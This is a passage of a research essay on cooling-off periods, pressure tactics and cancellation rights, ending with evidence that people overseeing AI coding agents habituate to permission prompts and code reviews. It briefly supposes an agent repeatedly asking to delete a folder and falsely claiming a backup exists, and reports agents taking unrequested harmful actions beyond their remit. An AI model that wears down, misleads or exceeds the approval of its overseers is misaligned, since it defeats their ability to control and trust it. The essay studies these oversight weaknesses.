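In *Take it or leave it*, Sugden, Wang and Zizzo (2019) tested time-limited offers on 209 people at the University of East Anglia, most of them students. Each person played 30 rounds of a shopping game and earned more real money by paying lower prices. In each round, six prices appeared on a screen one after another. People could usually return to an earlier price, but in half the rounds one of the first three prices was a special offer that disappeared after 4 or 12 seconds, just before the next price appeared.

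The researchers estimated how often people took the special offer when it cost the same as the best price they could expect to find if they turned it down. People took it 69% of the time when they had 12 seconds to decide and 55% of the time when they had 4 seconds, so the shorter deadline made them less likely to take the offer.

Their hurried choices were not noticeably worse, either. People chose a price when a lower one was available in only 1.7% of rounds, whether the prices came 4 or 12 seconds apart. They later faced the same choices as gambles with no time limit. Their hurried and unhurried answers matched about as often as people's answers usually do when they face the same gamble twice.

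This surprised readers of early drafts, and one worry was that people had taken the special offer in the slower rounds because they were bored and wanted to move on. So the researchers ran a second experiment with 136 people, in which the ordinary prices always came at 4-second intervals and only the time limit on the special offer varied. People took the offer 52% of the time with a limit of 4 seconds, 55% with 8, 70% with 12 and 61% with 18. With 2 seconds they took it only 32% of the time, but many seem to have run out of time while still thinking, which counted as a refusal.

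With 4 seconds or more, people took the special offer over half the time, so they somewhat preferred a guaranteed price to the chance of a better one. In a news release from the University of East Anglia, Sugden concluded that firms benefit from time-limited offers mainly because customers can't compare them with other offers, not because hurried customers reason badly.

Other experiments disagree about whether people accept such offers too readily, and together they show that haste can lead people to wrongly refuse an offer as well as wrongly accept one. In an experiment by Steffen Huck and Brian Wallace, summarised by Sugden and colleagues, shoppers took a time-limited price too often, though many seemed not to realise that the same shop might charge less on a second visit. In another, by Alexander Brown and two colleagues, buyers turned down good time-limited offers too often, especially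 if they had done badly on a test of reflective thinking.

All of these experiments leave out much of what happens in a doorstep sale. Sugden's participants made a simple choice over and over, whereas a householder hearing about an encyclopedia for the first time has far more to work out. The participants also had nobody in front of them, and the researchers deliberately studied the time limit without the anxiety that sellers create around it.

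Still, if deadlines do harm mainly by preventing comparison, a delay will help only people who can use it to find something out. In Sugden's game, people who had a few more seconds but nothing to look up were more likely to accept. Similarly, another ten minutes may not help an overseer decide whether to approve the deletion of a folder if they can't check whether a backup exists.

### Which kinds of pressure wear off

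Guilt and a sense of obligation, unlike a deadline, come from dealing with another person. In a field experiment published in 1975, Arnie Cann, Steven Sherman and Roy Elkes tested how long such feelings last. They phoned people on behalf of a road safety organisation and eventually asked them to hand out 15 brochures to friends. In a control group that heard only this request, 62% agreed.

The other people heard a different request first. Some were asked for a small favour, which they granted. Others were asked to stand on the pavement for two hours counting cars, and nearly all of them refused. The researchers then asked about the brochures, either straight away or in another call 7 to 10 days later.

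Granting the small favour made people more likely to take the brochures, both straight away and a week or more later. Dolinski's *Sequential techniques of social influence* reports that refusing to count cars had a large effect at first, with nearly 90% of those who had just refused agreeing to take the brochures. After the delay only 50% agreed, which was lower than in the control group, though the difference could be due to chance.

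The door-in-the-face effect had therefore disappeared within 10 days, and it may disappear much sooner. In their review, Feeley, Anker and Aloe found that the technique worked no better than a plain request when the two requests were more than a day apart.

Dolinski thinks guilt explains this better than a sense of owing the asker a concession. People send Christmas cards to those who sent them one a year earlier, so a feeling of obligation can easily last overnight, but guilt about refusing a stranger on the phone probably fades by the next day.

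The effect of agreeing to a small request lasts longer. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) asked people for a larger favour either immediately after they had agreed to a small request or two days later. After two days, they were more likely to agree than people who heard only the larger request, whether or not the same person made both requests. When the same person asked immediately, they were less likely to agree. The delay therefore helped a person who made both requests, perhaps because people resent being asked for more as soon as they have said yes.

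Dolinski doubts that the helpful self-image Freedman and Fraser proposed could last through days of ordinary life, in which people grant some requests and refuse others. He suggests that people grant small favours without much thought, and remember them only when a harder request makes them reflect. If so, a longer delay would help only if people forgot the favour.

A refusal can also affect how people respond to a later request. In *To comply or not comply*, Snyder and Cunningham asked some people to answer eight survey questions, expecting them to agree, and others to answer 50, expecting them to refuse. A different organisation later asked both groups to answer 30 questions. Of those who had received the small request, 52% agreed, and fewer of those who had received the large one did. Once the awkwardness of refusing has passed, having refused before seems to make refusing again easier,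 or at least no harder. This gives some support to rules that make websites or police wait before asking again.

These experiments are less encouraging for laws that let buyers cancel. The researchers put the delay before the second request, whereas a right to cancel begins after the buyer has said yes. The guilt that helped produce the yes may fade over the next few days, but the buyer's desire to be consistent with the agreement lasts. Nobody knows how many of the people who took the brochures because of guilt would have backed out a week later.

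### Sleeping on an unfair offer

Economists have tested delay more directly with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers a way to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. People often reject very unequal offers even though this costs them money, and anger seems to be one reason.

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students at Maastricht University play the game with €10. Half of the pairs played without a delay and filled in a questionnaire afterwards. In the other pairs, the second player saw the offer, then spent about ten minutes on the questionnaire before answering. Nobody accepted an offer of €1 without the delay, but 66% did with it. For offers of €2, acceptance was 16% without the delay and 75% with it. The delay made no clear difference to how people answered more generous offers.

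This large effect from a ten-minute delay is based on very few people. Each version had 42 people answering offers, and only some of them received a low one. The result for €2 only just passes the usual test for statistical significance.

Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran a much larger experiment online, with 1,250 people and a 24-hour delay. The proposer could offer an equal split of ten points or keep eight and offer two. The second player answered at once and only then learned that everyone would have a chance to change their answer, through a link emailed a day later. Some pairs received €1 for each point, while others received lottery tickets worth €1 each on average, with six prizes of €500.

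The delay had little effect on the people playing for cash. Of the 94 who were offered two points, 40 rejected the offer at first and 37 did a day later. Among the 112 playing for lottery tickets, rejections fell from 31 to 23. The researchers concluded that a cooling-off period works when people feel a lot is at stake.

The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. In the lottery group, 11 people switched from no to yes and three switched from yes to no. The researchers tested only whether the delay reduced rejections, and found that chance alone would produce such a result about 3% of the time. A test that allowed for a change in either direction would give about 6%. In the cash group, nine people switched to yes and six to no, a small difference.

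A day's delay also didn't remove all the anger. When asked how they had felt while making their final decision, people with the unequal offer reported more anger and envy than those with the equal one. Anger was about as strong in the lottery group as in the cash group. Most people in the lottery group who switched to yes said that two tickets were better than none. They may still have been angry but had time to decide that the money mattered more.

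The effect may have been much larger in Maastricht because people there had not answered before the delay. Participants in the online experiment had already said yes or no, and Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. If that is the explanation, it is better to make people wait before they answer than to let them change their answer later. But the experiments differed in other ways. In the online cash group, 57% immediately accepted two points, compared with 16% for the same sum in Maastricht, so there was much less room for the online delay to increase acceptance.

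In both experiments, the delay mostly moved people towards accepting, which counts against the idea that a cooling-off period protects people from agreeing to things. In Maastricht, the most profitable offer for proposers was half without the delay and €1 with it. The delay weakened the protection that anger had given people against unequal offers.

This was good for them only if they had no good reason to refuse. Someone who turns down €2 out of spite and never meets the other player again has just lost €2. But an overseer may have good reason to be irritated by an agent's fourth request to delete a folder. Ten minutes later, the same request may seem reasonable, especially if the overseer has forgotten why they refused the first three.

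### Waiting periods outside the laboratory

The best-studied compulsory waits are American laws that make people wait several days to collect a handgun. Supporters hope that someone who wants a gun in a moment of rage or despair will feel differently by the time they can collect it.

In 2017 Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared changes in gun deaths from 1970 to 2014 in US states that introduced or dropped a waiting period for gun purchases with changes in other states over the same years. Waiting periods were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides and 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides.

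States that adopt a waiting period may differ from those that don't, and may change other policies at the same time. The federal Brady Act offers a better test because it imposed a wait of up to five business days on many states between 1994 and 1998, whether or not they wanted one. Luca and colleagues found a similar fall in gun homicides when they analysed those years separately. But the Act also required background checks, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the wait. An earlier study of the Act by Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook found no clear effect on homicides, and found a fall in gun suicides only among people aged 55 and over.

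Griffin Edwards and three colleagues studied waiting periods for gun purchases between 1990 and 2013. They found that the delays were associated with 2% to 5% fewer gun suicides and no clear change in homicides. Suicides by other means did not clearly rise, which suggests that the delays prevented some deaths rather than only changing the method.

Christoph Koenig and David Schindler looked for impulsive buyers in the sharp rise in US demand for guns in late 2012, after Barack Obama's re-election and the Sandy Hook school shooting. Handgun sales rose less in states where buyers could not take a gun home immediately, and homicide rates there were about 2% lower than one would otherwise expect. Some people evidently would have bought a handgun that day but were unwilling to wait for it. The extra trip may have deterred others.

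These laws address a buyer's own state of mind, and there is usually no seller who keeps coming back. They also delay the delivery of the gun, so a buyer who does nothing further doesn't get one. That is a much stronger safeguard than a right to return the gun within three days.

A Chinese divorce law comes closer to requiring confirmation. Since January 2021, couples who apply to divorce by agreement have had to wait 30 days, during which either spouse can withdraw the application. They must then return together within another 30 days to collect the certificate, or the application lapses. According to China's Ministry of Civil Affairs, divorces by agreement fell from about 3.7 million in 2020 to 2.1 million in 2021.

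A fall of more than 40% is far larger than any effect in the handgun studies, but it is much harder to interpret. The law took effect nationwide at once, so there were no unaffected provinces to compare. Some couples probably hurried to divorce before it began, which would exaggerate the drop. Divorces through the courts, where the 30-day rule does not apply, rose from about 600,000 to 700,000, and reached about a million in 2023. By then, divorces by agreement had also risen again, to about 2.6 million.

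The figures also can't separate couples who both changed their minds from couples in which only one spouse did, because either spouse can stop the divorce by not appearing on the day. The 30-day wait is intended to protect people from a hasty decision, but it also gives a controlling spouse time to apply pressure.

Since October 2023, firms selling crypto-assets such as bitcoin in the UK have had to make first-time customers wait at least 24 hours before investing, and then ask whether they want to go ahead. Firms can count how many customers never return, but some of those will have bought elsewhere or found the process too much trouble. Comparing purchases before and after the rule does not isolate its effect either, because the same package of rules introduced risk warnings and banned bonuses for recommending a friend, and the price of bitcoin more than doubled in the following six months.

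### When the reason for saying yes remains

A 24-hour wait should help a crypto buyer who was afraid of missing that evening's price. It will probably help much less if the buyer believes the price can only go up, because they will still believe that the next day. They may even spend the wait reading posts by people who agree.

Waiting can also make a doubtful claim more convincing. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an experiment in which students read articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. Immediately afterwards, the trustworthy sources had changed more minds. Four weeks later that advantage had disappeared, partly because more students now agreed with the untrustworthy sources. The students seem to have remembered the claims but stopped connecting them with their sources. Later research found that this happens only under certain conditions, such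 as when people learn that a source is unreliable after reading its argument. Most cooling-off periods are also much shorter than four weeks. Still, there is little reason to expect a false claim to become less convincing just because time has passed.

Commitment causes a similar problem. Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, reviewed the experiments and found that raising the cost after someone has agreed works best when the agreement was public and the increase is small. Signing a contract in front of a salesman is fairly public, so these results suggest that many buyers who discover a modest delivery charge during the cooling-off period will accept it, even if they would have refused the full price at the start.

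A delay is therefore most likely to help when someone says yes because of a feeling or situation that will soon pass, and it helps more if they have not yet committed themselves. Christian White's reason for signing disappeared when the magazine seller left, so even an hour's wait before the contract became binding might have been enough. An overseer who approves a deletion because the agent has wrongly said that a backup exists will probably approve it again the next day, unless someone checks for the backup in the meantime.

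## Do people use the chance to change their minds?

Some people want to get out of a contract within hours of signing it, as White did. Sovern cites a 1966 law review article on the fraud files of Philadelphia's district attorney, which were full of complaints from buyers who had asked to cancel that quickly and were refused. A cancellation right lets such buyers out, but most surveys suggest that few people use it, and researchers disagree about why.

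### How often buyers cancel

The first study, published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1969, looked at Connecticut, where buyers had one day to cancel. Of the roughly 44 dealers who answered, only seven said any customer had used the right, and only two of those had seen it used more than three times. Legal Aid lawyers said no client had come to them for advice before the day was up. The researchers thought one day was too short, mainly because most buyers do not reconsider a purchase until the goods arrive, but they doubted three days would make much difference.

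In 1971 the Michigan Consumer Council told the Federal Trade Commission about 68 people who had complained to it about door-to-door sales. Only seven of them had asked the seller to cancel within three business days. The share among all unhappy buyers may have been higher, because anyone who cancelled without trouble would have had no reason to complain to the council.

The Commission sponsored two surveys in 1981, seven years after its three-day rule took effect. In one, researchers questioned more than 1,400 consumers. Hundreds had bought something in the past year from a seller at the door, at work or at a "product party", and none had used the rule to cancel. But only 28 buyers counted as dissatisfied, and only seven had been unhappy before the goods came. For 82% of buyers, the goods came after the three days had ended. The finding that nobody cancelled is therefore based on only a handful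 of people who had a reason to cancel in time.

The other 1981 survey asked executives in door-to-door selling what the rule had cost them. Their estimates implied that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days, whether or not they relied on the rule. This figure may be too low, since 35% of the executives did not know of any cancellations or said that distributors handled them.

Cancellation rates also varied widely between firms. Of the 47 executives who reported cancellations, 25 put the rate at 1%, but seven put it at 20% or more. Firms with many contracts and few cancellations evidently pulled the overall average down. The firms with high rates may have used more pressure, sold worse goods or explained the right to cancel more clearly.

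For Sovern's 2010 survey, three research assistants phoned 1,875 businesses, and 200 of them, or 10.7%, agreed to answer questions. Of the 155 that gave customers a written notice of the right to cancel, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, 29% said fewer than 1% did, and 10% gave answers such as "very few". Only 3% said that a tenth or more of their buyers cancelled. By comparison, American shops took back almost 9% of what they sold in 2012, although that figure includes unwanted gifts and fraud, and shoppers had been able to look at the goods before buying.

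Nine in ten firms did not take part. Sovern suspects that those that did were more conscientious than the rest and so gave their customers less reason to cancel. Most of the participating firms were home-improvement contractors, and the others were gyms. None sold only door to door, which few firms still did by then.

A survey of consumers in the Australian state of Victoria suggested greater use of cooling-off rights. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), which drew on 1,500 phone interviews, found that about 8% of consumers had used such a right in the previous two years. Victoria's rights also covered houses and second-hand cars. The 8% is a share of people, not of contracts. If people signed an average of four such contracts in two years, and 8% of people cancelled one, buyers would have cancelled 2% of contracts.

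People who cancelled in Victoria often did so just after signing or just before the period ended. Those who cancelled early probably regretted the purchase as soon as the seller left. Those who cancelled late may have needed a deadline to act, in which case a longer period would mostly have postponed their decision. Consumers rarely cancelled contracts for building work or retirement homes, because the negotiations take so long that people with doubts drop out before they sign.

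### Were buyers simply satisfied?

Fred McChesney argued in 1984 that people rarely used the Commission's rule because they were overwhelmingly satisfied with their purchases. On this view, consumers paid for a rule that addressed a problem that hardly existed.

The 1981 survey of consumers gives McChesney considerable support. Of the buyers surveyed, 78% were very satisfied. Nobody used the three-day right to cancel, but ignorance does not seem to be the reason, since 43% mentioned the right without prompting and another 41% said they knew of it when asked. People also seemed able to refuse, as about seven in ten of those approached by a door-to-door seller had bought nothing.

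Many buyers may also not have needed the legal right. Of the 53 executives who knew how their company had worked before the rule, 81% said it had already let customers cancel, usually for longer than three days. Customers who had that longer period had no reason to decide within three days.

Recent Australian evidence fits less well with the idea that buyers are satisfied. *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread*, a July 2026 summary by the country's consumer regulator, the ACCC, reports that about 28% of the consumers surveyed had bought something after an unsolicited approach in the past two years. Around 40% of these buyers had regretted a purchase, and more than 60% had had problems with one.

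Those buyers had ten business days to cancel. The regulator's summary gives no cancellation rate, but the rate would have to be far higher than in almost any earlier survey for cancellations to account for 40% of buyers. Some of them must have discovered a problem too late to cancel, for instance when solar panels turned out to be faulty months after the sale. Others may not have known they could cancel, because buyers reported that only 63% of salespeople had told them.

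### Did sellers stop using pressure?

Cancellations might also be rare because the right to cancel frightened sellers into behaving better. At the 1971 hearings, several officials and consumer groups said complaints had fallen sharply once their states had a cooling-off law. The Maryland Consumers Association had received no complaints about home sales since that state's law took effect, and an adviser in Utah said many disreputable dealers had left the state. Other witnesses had seen little change. The attorney for an Illinois village said the state's law had had "not too much" effect there.

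A fall in complaints is weak evidence of deterrence, because a buyer who can cancel has less need to complain. Comparing places with and without a law gives better evidence. The 1981 survey did this for telephone sales, which only some states' laws covered. In those states 77% of buyers were very satisfied, compared with 70% elsewhere, but the samples were small. People in states without such a law were slightly more likely to think they could cancel, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to the law.

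The Australian survey supports Sovern's doubts about deterrence. Fifteen years after the ten-day right took effect, two-thirds of respondents said they had felt pressured by unsolicited sellers.

Fines seem to have worked better on some firms. WEstjustice's *Knock it off!* (2017), a report by Melbourne community lawyers, describes how the energy companies AGL, Origin and EnergyAustralia stopped selling door to door after the regulator's court cases led to large penalties. This is a reason to ban high-pressure selling, at least where the seller is a large company that courts can easily reach.

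### What holds buyers back

In the 1981 survey, most dissatisfied buyers who had done nothing said they weren't that dissatisfied. But 27% thought that acting would do no good, 19% thought it was too much trouble and 27% did not want to offend the salesperson. These percentages are rough because they come from fewer than 28 people. Still, some buyers apparently felt it would be rude to cancel even by letter, after the salesperson had left.

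People also tend to value things more once they own them, which economists call the endowment effect. Jack Knetsch gave people either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then offered them a swap. Because the groups were random, they should have liked mugs about equally. Yet 89% of the people with a mug kept it, while only 10% of the people with chocolate chose to swap it for a mug.

The effect may apply even to buyers who are waiting for the goods, since another experiment found that holding a coupon for a restaurant made people prefer it. People also underestimate how attached they will become, so a buyer who signs thinking they can always cancel may want the encyclopedia more the next morning than they expected. Someone who still intends to cancel may keep putting it off until it is too late.

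Buyers seem more likely to cancel when sellers tell them about their right to do so, rather than only giving them a written notice. In Sovern's survey, 53% of the firms that gave only the notice said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of firms that also told buyers about the right. At least 1% of buyers cancelled at 20% of the notice-only firms and 43% of the others, according to the firms' own reports. One firm that didn't mention the right explained that doing so might "induce a cancellation".

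Telling buyers about their right to cancel reaches those who do not read contracts, and it may also make cancelling seem more acceptable. But the firms chose whether to mention the right, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. One respondent mentioned it when a customer was hesitating. If others did the same, some of the buyers who heard about the right were already likely to cancel. The effect is also limited, since most firms that told buyers still reported that fewer than 1% cancelled.

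Inertia and commitment fit the Australian figures better than satisfaction or deterrence does. The older American figures are compatible with all three explanations.

### When the right helps the seller

If commitment stops buyers from cancelling, sellers have a reason to strengthen it. Hoeppner (2014), in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, argues that a right to cancel gives sellers an incentive to get an agreement that will last beyond the cooling-off period.

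If a sale is final once the buyer signs, a sales tactic can work even if its effect wears off within the hour, but a right to cancel makes tactics with lasting effects more valuable. The experiments on delay suggest that guilt about refusing fades within days, while the wish to be consistent with an earlier yes can last much longer. A seller who used to make customers feel guilty might therefore do better to have them explain, in their own words, why their children need an encyclopedia.

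The right to cancel can also make signing easier, but cancelling takes effort, such as finding the form and dealing with the seller. Hoeppner argues that this effort and the psychological pull of the agreement reinforce each other, so buyers keep the agreement. Hoeppner predicts that too many people will sign at the door and too few will cancel.

Suppose that 10 householders in 100 sign when a signature is final, and 14 sign when they know they can cancel. The right to cancel then reduces the number of binding contracts only if more than four of the 14 use it. If only one cancels, the seller ends up with 13 sales instead of 10. The right will have done little for people who signed under pressure, although some of the extra buyers will be cautious people who are glad they bought.

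Hoeppner derives this prediction from economic theory and earlier research on behaviour, and the evidence for it is only indirect. In Sovern's survey, nearly a third of firms thought that the right made buyers more willing to buy, but most did not. Gerard Brody, head of the Consumer Action Law Centre, a Melbourne legal advice group, said in its statement *Cooling off doesn’t work* that sales staff use the right as false reassurance, knowing that very few people will cancel. Paul Harrison, a marketing researcher at Deakin University in Australia, told The New Daily (2016) that sales staff are trained to get a signature "on the night", because people are then less likely to change their minds. Brody and Harrison were both campaigning to change the law, but Brody's group had also handled many such cases.

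Hoeppner's remedy is to reverse the default, so that the law presumes the buyer has withdrawn unless the buyer says otherwise. This confirmation requirement is much like the one American consumer lawyers drafted in 1970. Australians call it an "opt-in" model.

### Cancelling and confirming compared

Harrison and a colleague, Josh Newton, compared the two defaults in an online experiment that the Consumer Action Law Centre commissioned. Most of the 759 participants never faced either default, although Harrison's article says the experiment tested how 759 consumers responded to them. According to the Centre's *Australian Consumer Law Review* (2016), participants first chose between $2 straight away and $1 plus a chance of winning $25. Only the 240 who chose the gamble went on to the main part of the experiment, and the researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 60. The control group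 simply received the gamble, while the other three groups had 48 hours in which they could act.

| Group | If they did nothing | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Could cancel | Kept the gamble | Nobody cancelled |
| Had to confirm, and received an email asking them to | Got the $2 instead | Some confirmed |
| Had to confirm without a reminder | Got the $2 instead | Nobody confirmed |

Two accounts disagree about the group that received an email. Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016) reports that 30% changed to the alternative when prompted, and infers that they considered it better. But Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* reports that around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them, which suggests that 30% confirmed and 70% lost the gamble by staying silent. Harrison's version seems more likely. The law centre also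 says that everyone in the group without a reminder "did not change" their decision, although they all lost the gamble by doing nothing, so it may have described the 70% in the same way.

The experiment is good evidence that the default matters. People were randomly assigned to groups, so about as many in each must have still wanted the gamble two days later. Yet all 60 people who could cancel kept it, and all 60 who had to confirm without a reminder lost it.

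That is a serious problem for both the case against cooling-off periods and the case for confirmation. Consumer Action Law Centre is right that failing to cancel doesn't prove a person is satisfied, but by the same reasoning, failing to confirm doesn't prove they regret the choice. Everyone who had to confirm had chosen the gamble without pressure from a salesperson, and all those who received no reminder lost it under the rule.

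The stakes were also small. Someone who cancelled gave up a chance of $25 for a certain $1, which is little reason to send an email. A person who has just agreed to pay thousands of dollars for solar panels has far more reason to act, whether to cancel or to confirm. And because the group had only 60 people, the true cancellation rate could be as high as about 5% even though none of them cancelled. That is higher than the rate most firms in Sovern's survey reported. The experiment therefore does not show that real buyers never cancel.

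### The proposal and what lawmakers did with it

Harrison proposes that a contract signed at home should lapse unless the buyer contacts the company to confirm it between 24 and 48 hours later. The seller could not contact the buyer in the meantime, and so could not press them to confirm. The Consumer Action Law Centre wanted a similar rule, but one that made buyers wait at least 48 hours after the sale before confirming.

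Harrison argues that customers who want a good product badly enough will confirm. In the experiment, the only people who confirmed had received a reminder from the provider, and the proposal would forbid such reminders. This gives some support to critics who worry that the model could be "too effective", as WEstjustice puts it, because people who do want to buy will fail to confirm through apathy or disorganisation. A reminder in fixed wording from someone other than the seller might solve this without giving the seller another chance to persuade buyers.

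Australian officials were reviewing the country's consumer law when the results came out. Their interim report of October 2016 had listed four options: an opt-in model, keeping the existing rules, adding rights for long-running service contracts, or making the rules stricter for expensive purchases and looser for cheap ones. In April 2017 they chose to keep the existing rules, saying they knew too little about unsolicited selling outside a few industries to judge how a change would affect honest traders. Ministers told them to begin studying unsolicited selling across the whole economy in 2017–18.

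Australia already had a compulsory delay in one market. Since January 2016, vocational colleges had had to wait two business days after a student enrolled before accepting their application for a government loan. Colleges had been signing up huge numbers of people, often through unsolicited selling, which cost the public billions of dollars. WEstjustice suggested testing the opt-in model on solar panel sales, another troubled market, before extending it.

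The idea returned in March 2025, when the Consumer Action Law Centre formally complained to the regulator about unsolicited selling. In July 2026 the ACCC recommended replacing the ten-day cancellation right with an opt-in model. Buyers would have to confirm a sale within a set period, separately from the sales conversation, before it took effect or the seller could take payment. The ACCC also recommended higher penalties and a review within two years. Its summary does not mention a ban on contacting buyers before they confirm, which was central to Harrison's proposal.

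By then the Consumer Action Law Centre wanted a complete ban on unsolicited selling. Its *ACCC releases blistering report on harms* called the reforms "lukewarm" and objected that an opt-in model relies on salespeople with a history of breaking the law to do the right thing. The objection has some force, because a dishonest salesperson could send the confirmation from the customer's own phone before leaving the house. But under the present law, a seller can usually keep a sale by not mentioning the right to cancel, whereas failing to mention a confirmation requirement would usually lose it.

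## Are people who oversee AI worn down?

A programmer working with an AI agent may approve a hundred actions in a day. Nearly all are harmless, and most take effect at once, whereas a householder who signs a contract at the door makes one decision and has days to reconsider it. There is now fairly good evidence that many people who approve actions this way stop checking them, but much less evidence that AI systems pressure them.

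### What paid testers let through

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which was deciding whether an automated check should replace most of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the text of the prompt was changed.

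Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that the check would have allowed. Using both would have caught 89.6% of the commands, hardly more than the check alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits habituation. But they missed about 83% even early on, so a long run of prompts in the session can't explain most of the failure. Some testers may have already been in the habit of approving prompts without much thought, after clicking through thousands at work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test could do harm.

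The fall may also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since testers who approved everything without reading would have got there sooner than careful ones. To rule this out, researchers would have to plant the command at a random point for each tester and compare people who saw similar numbers of prompts overall.

People might do better or worse in their own work. The testers worked on code that was not theirs, in an environment built for the study, and a programmer with files to lose would presumably read more carefully. But dangerous commands are probably much rarer in ordinary work than the study's one per session, so people have less reason to look for them.

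Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain a product change that lets its agent work longer without stopping. The software developer Simon Willison wanted independent confirmation of other security claims in the same announcement, but accepted that confirmation fatigue is real.

### What users do with real requests

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence that they are worn down, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Comparing prompts with plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting, is more informative. Users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission prompts.

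Part of that gap has nothing to do with attention. People have opinions about many of the choices in a plan, and they may reject a plan just to ask for a better version. Still, people who use Claude Code are evidently willing to say no to it. This fits habituation to a particular kind of request better than a general weariness that would make people agree to anything.

Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have switched off the permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a kind of command that can run other programs. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. As with cookie banners, users can stop the prompts by giving broad enough permission, but not by refusing.

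Repeated prompts can therefore wear people down even when nobody designed them to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Some agents run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach. The sandbox often blocks legitimate work too, and the software then offers to run the command again outside it. The paper found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off altogether. This is in effect attrition, because users give up a protection to stop the questions. Public reports can't show how common this is, though.

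Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen which system to use, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, where harm is much more likely than usual.

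### What practitioners say about themselves

People describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

Three-quarters of the practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider access to the machine. The command in Anthropic's test was clearly dangerous, so people with this habit should have had a good chance of noticing it. Either the testers were much less careful than the practitioners, or practitioners overestimate how often they catch dangerous requests. The second explanation is at least plausible, because people usually learn that they missed a dangerous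 request only if it does visible damage.

Another experiment, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, supports the same conclusion. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

Becoming less careful can also be reasonable. About 32% of the practitioners said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. One interviewee complained that reading everything would defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". If reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds and one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a person reads for nearly three hours for each dangerous prompt. That much reading is worthwhile to prevent the deletion of a customer database, but not the loss of a draft.

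Attention can also recover. One practitioner became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. But a dangerous request usually looks much like the safe ones around it, so people can't easily save their attention for the requests that need it.

### Reviewers of AI-written code

People who review finished code have more time than those who answer permission prompts. On the website GitHub, an agent can propose a change to a shared program (a pull request), and a human reviewer then approves it, asks for changes or just comments. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests over seven months of 2025, writing 11,429 reviews in total.

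The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later one. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change. Over the same months, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest, and the comments became shorter.

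The median time between an agent submitting its code and the reviewer responding rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time is probably waiting, since a typical pull request takes far less than 13 hours to read. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had built up a backlog and were leaving routine work from agents until last. Reviewers might then have spent less time on each piece of code when they reached it, but the study did not measure reading time.

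Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left about half a comment fewer per review, while those whose rate hardly changed commented about as much as before. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely.

But the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully people review code. Reviewers often comment because they want something changed, so someone who reads as carefully as ever but finds fewer faults will also comment less. Improvements in the agents' code would produce the same figures, and such improvements are quite likely, since all four main agents in the study received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality.

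They also compared agents' code with people's code for the same projects. In January 2025 reviewers approved 31% of agents' proposals and 38% of people's. By June the approval rate was about ten percentage points higher for agents than for people. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient about all code, but better agents could explain the change.

The best evidence that software updates don't explain the trend comes from an analysis that separated reviewers' experience from the date. Of the reviewers whom the researchers could analyse this way, 65% became more likely to approve code as they did more reviews, after allowing for the date. Only 46% became more likely to approve it at later dates. If software updates explained the trend, the date should have mattered more. Experience and date are hard to separate, though, because each person gains experience over time, and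 half of the reviewers had written 17 reviews or fewer. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions, and so received better code.

Planting faults in the code, as Anthropic did with commands, would give a clearer answer, and so would tracking how many defects were later found in approved code. The study shows that reviewers changed their behaviour, and habituation is one of two good explanations. Even in their latest reviews, they approved only about 42% of the proposals.

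### No intent needed

These findings can all be explained by people learning, correctly, that the last 50 requests were harmless. The AI doesn't have to be trying to get approval, and people's willpower doesn't have to be running out. In Anthropic's test, most of the testers approved a dangerous command the first time they saw it, even though the agent did not argue, invent a deadline or ask again after a refusal.

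### Apps that won't say goodbye

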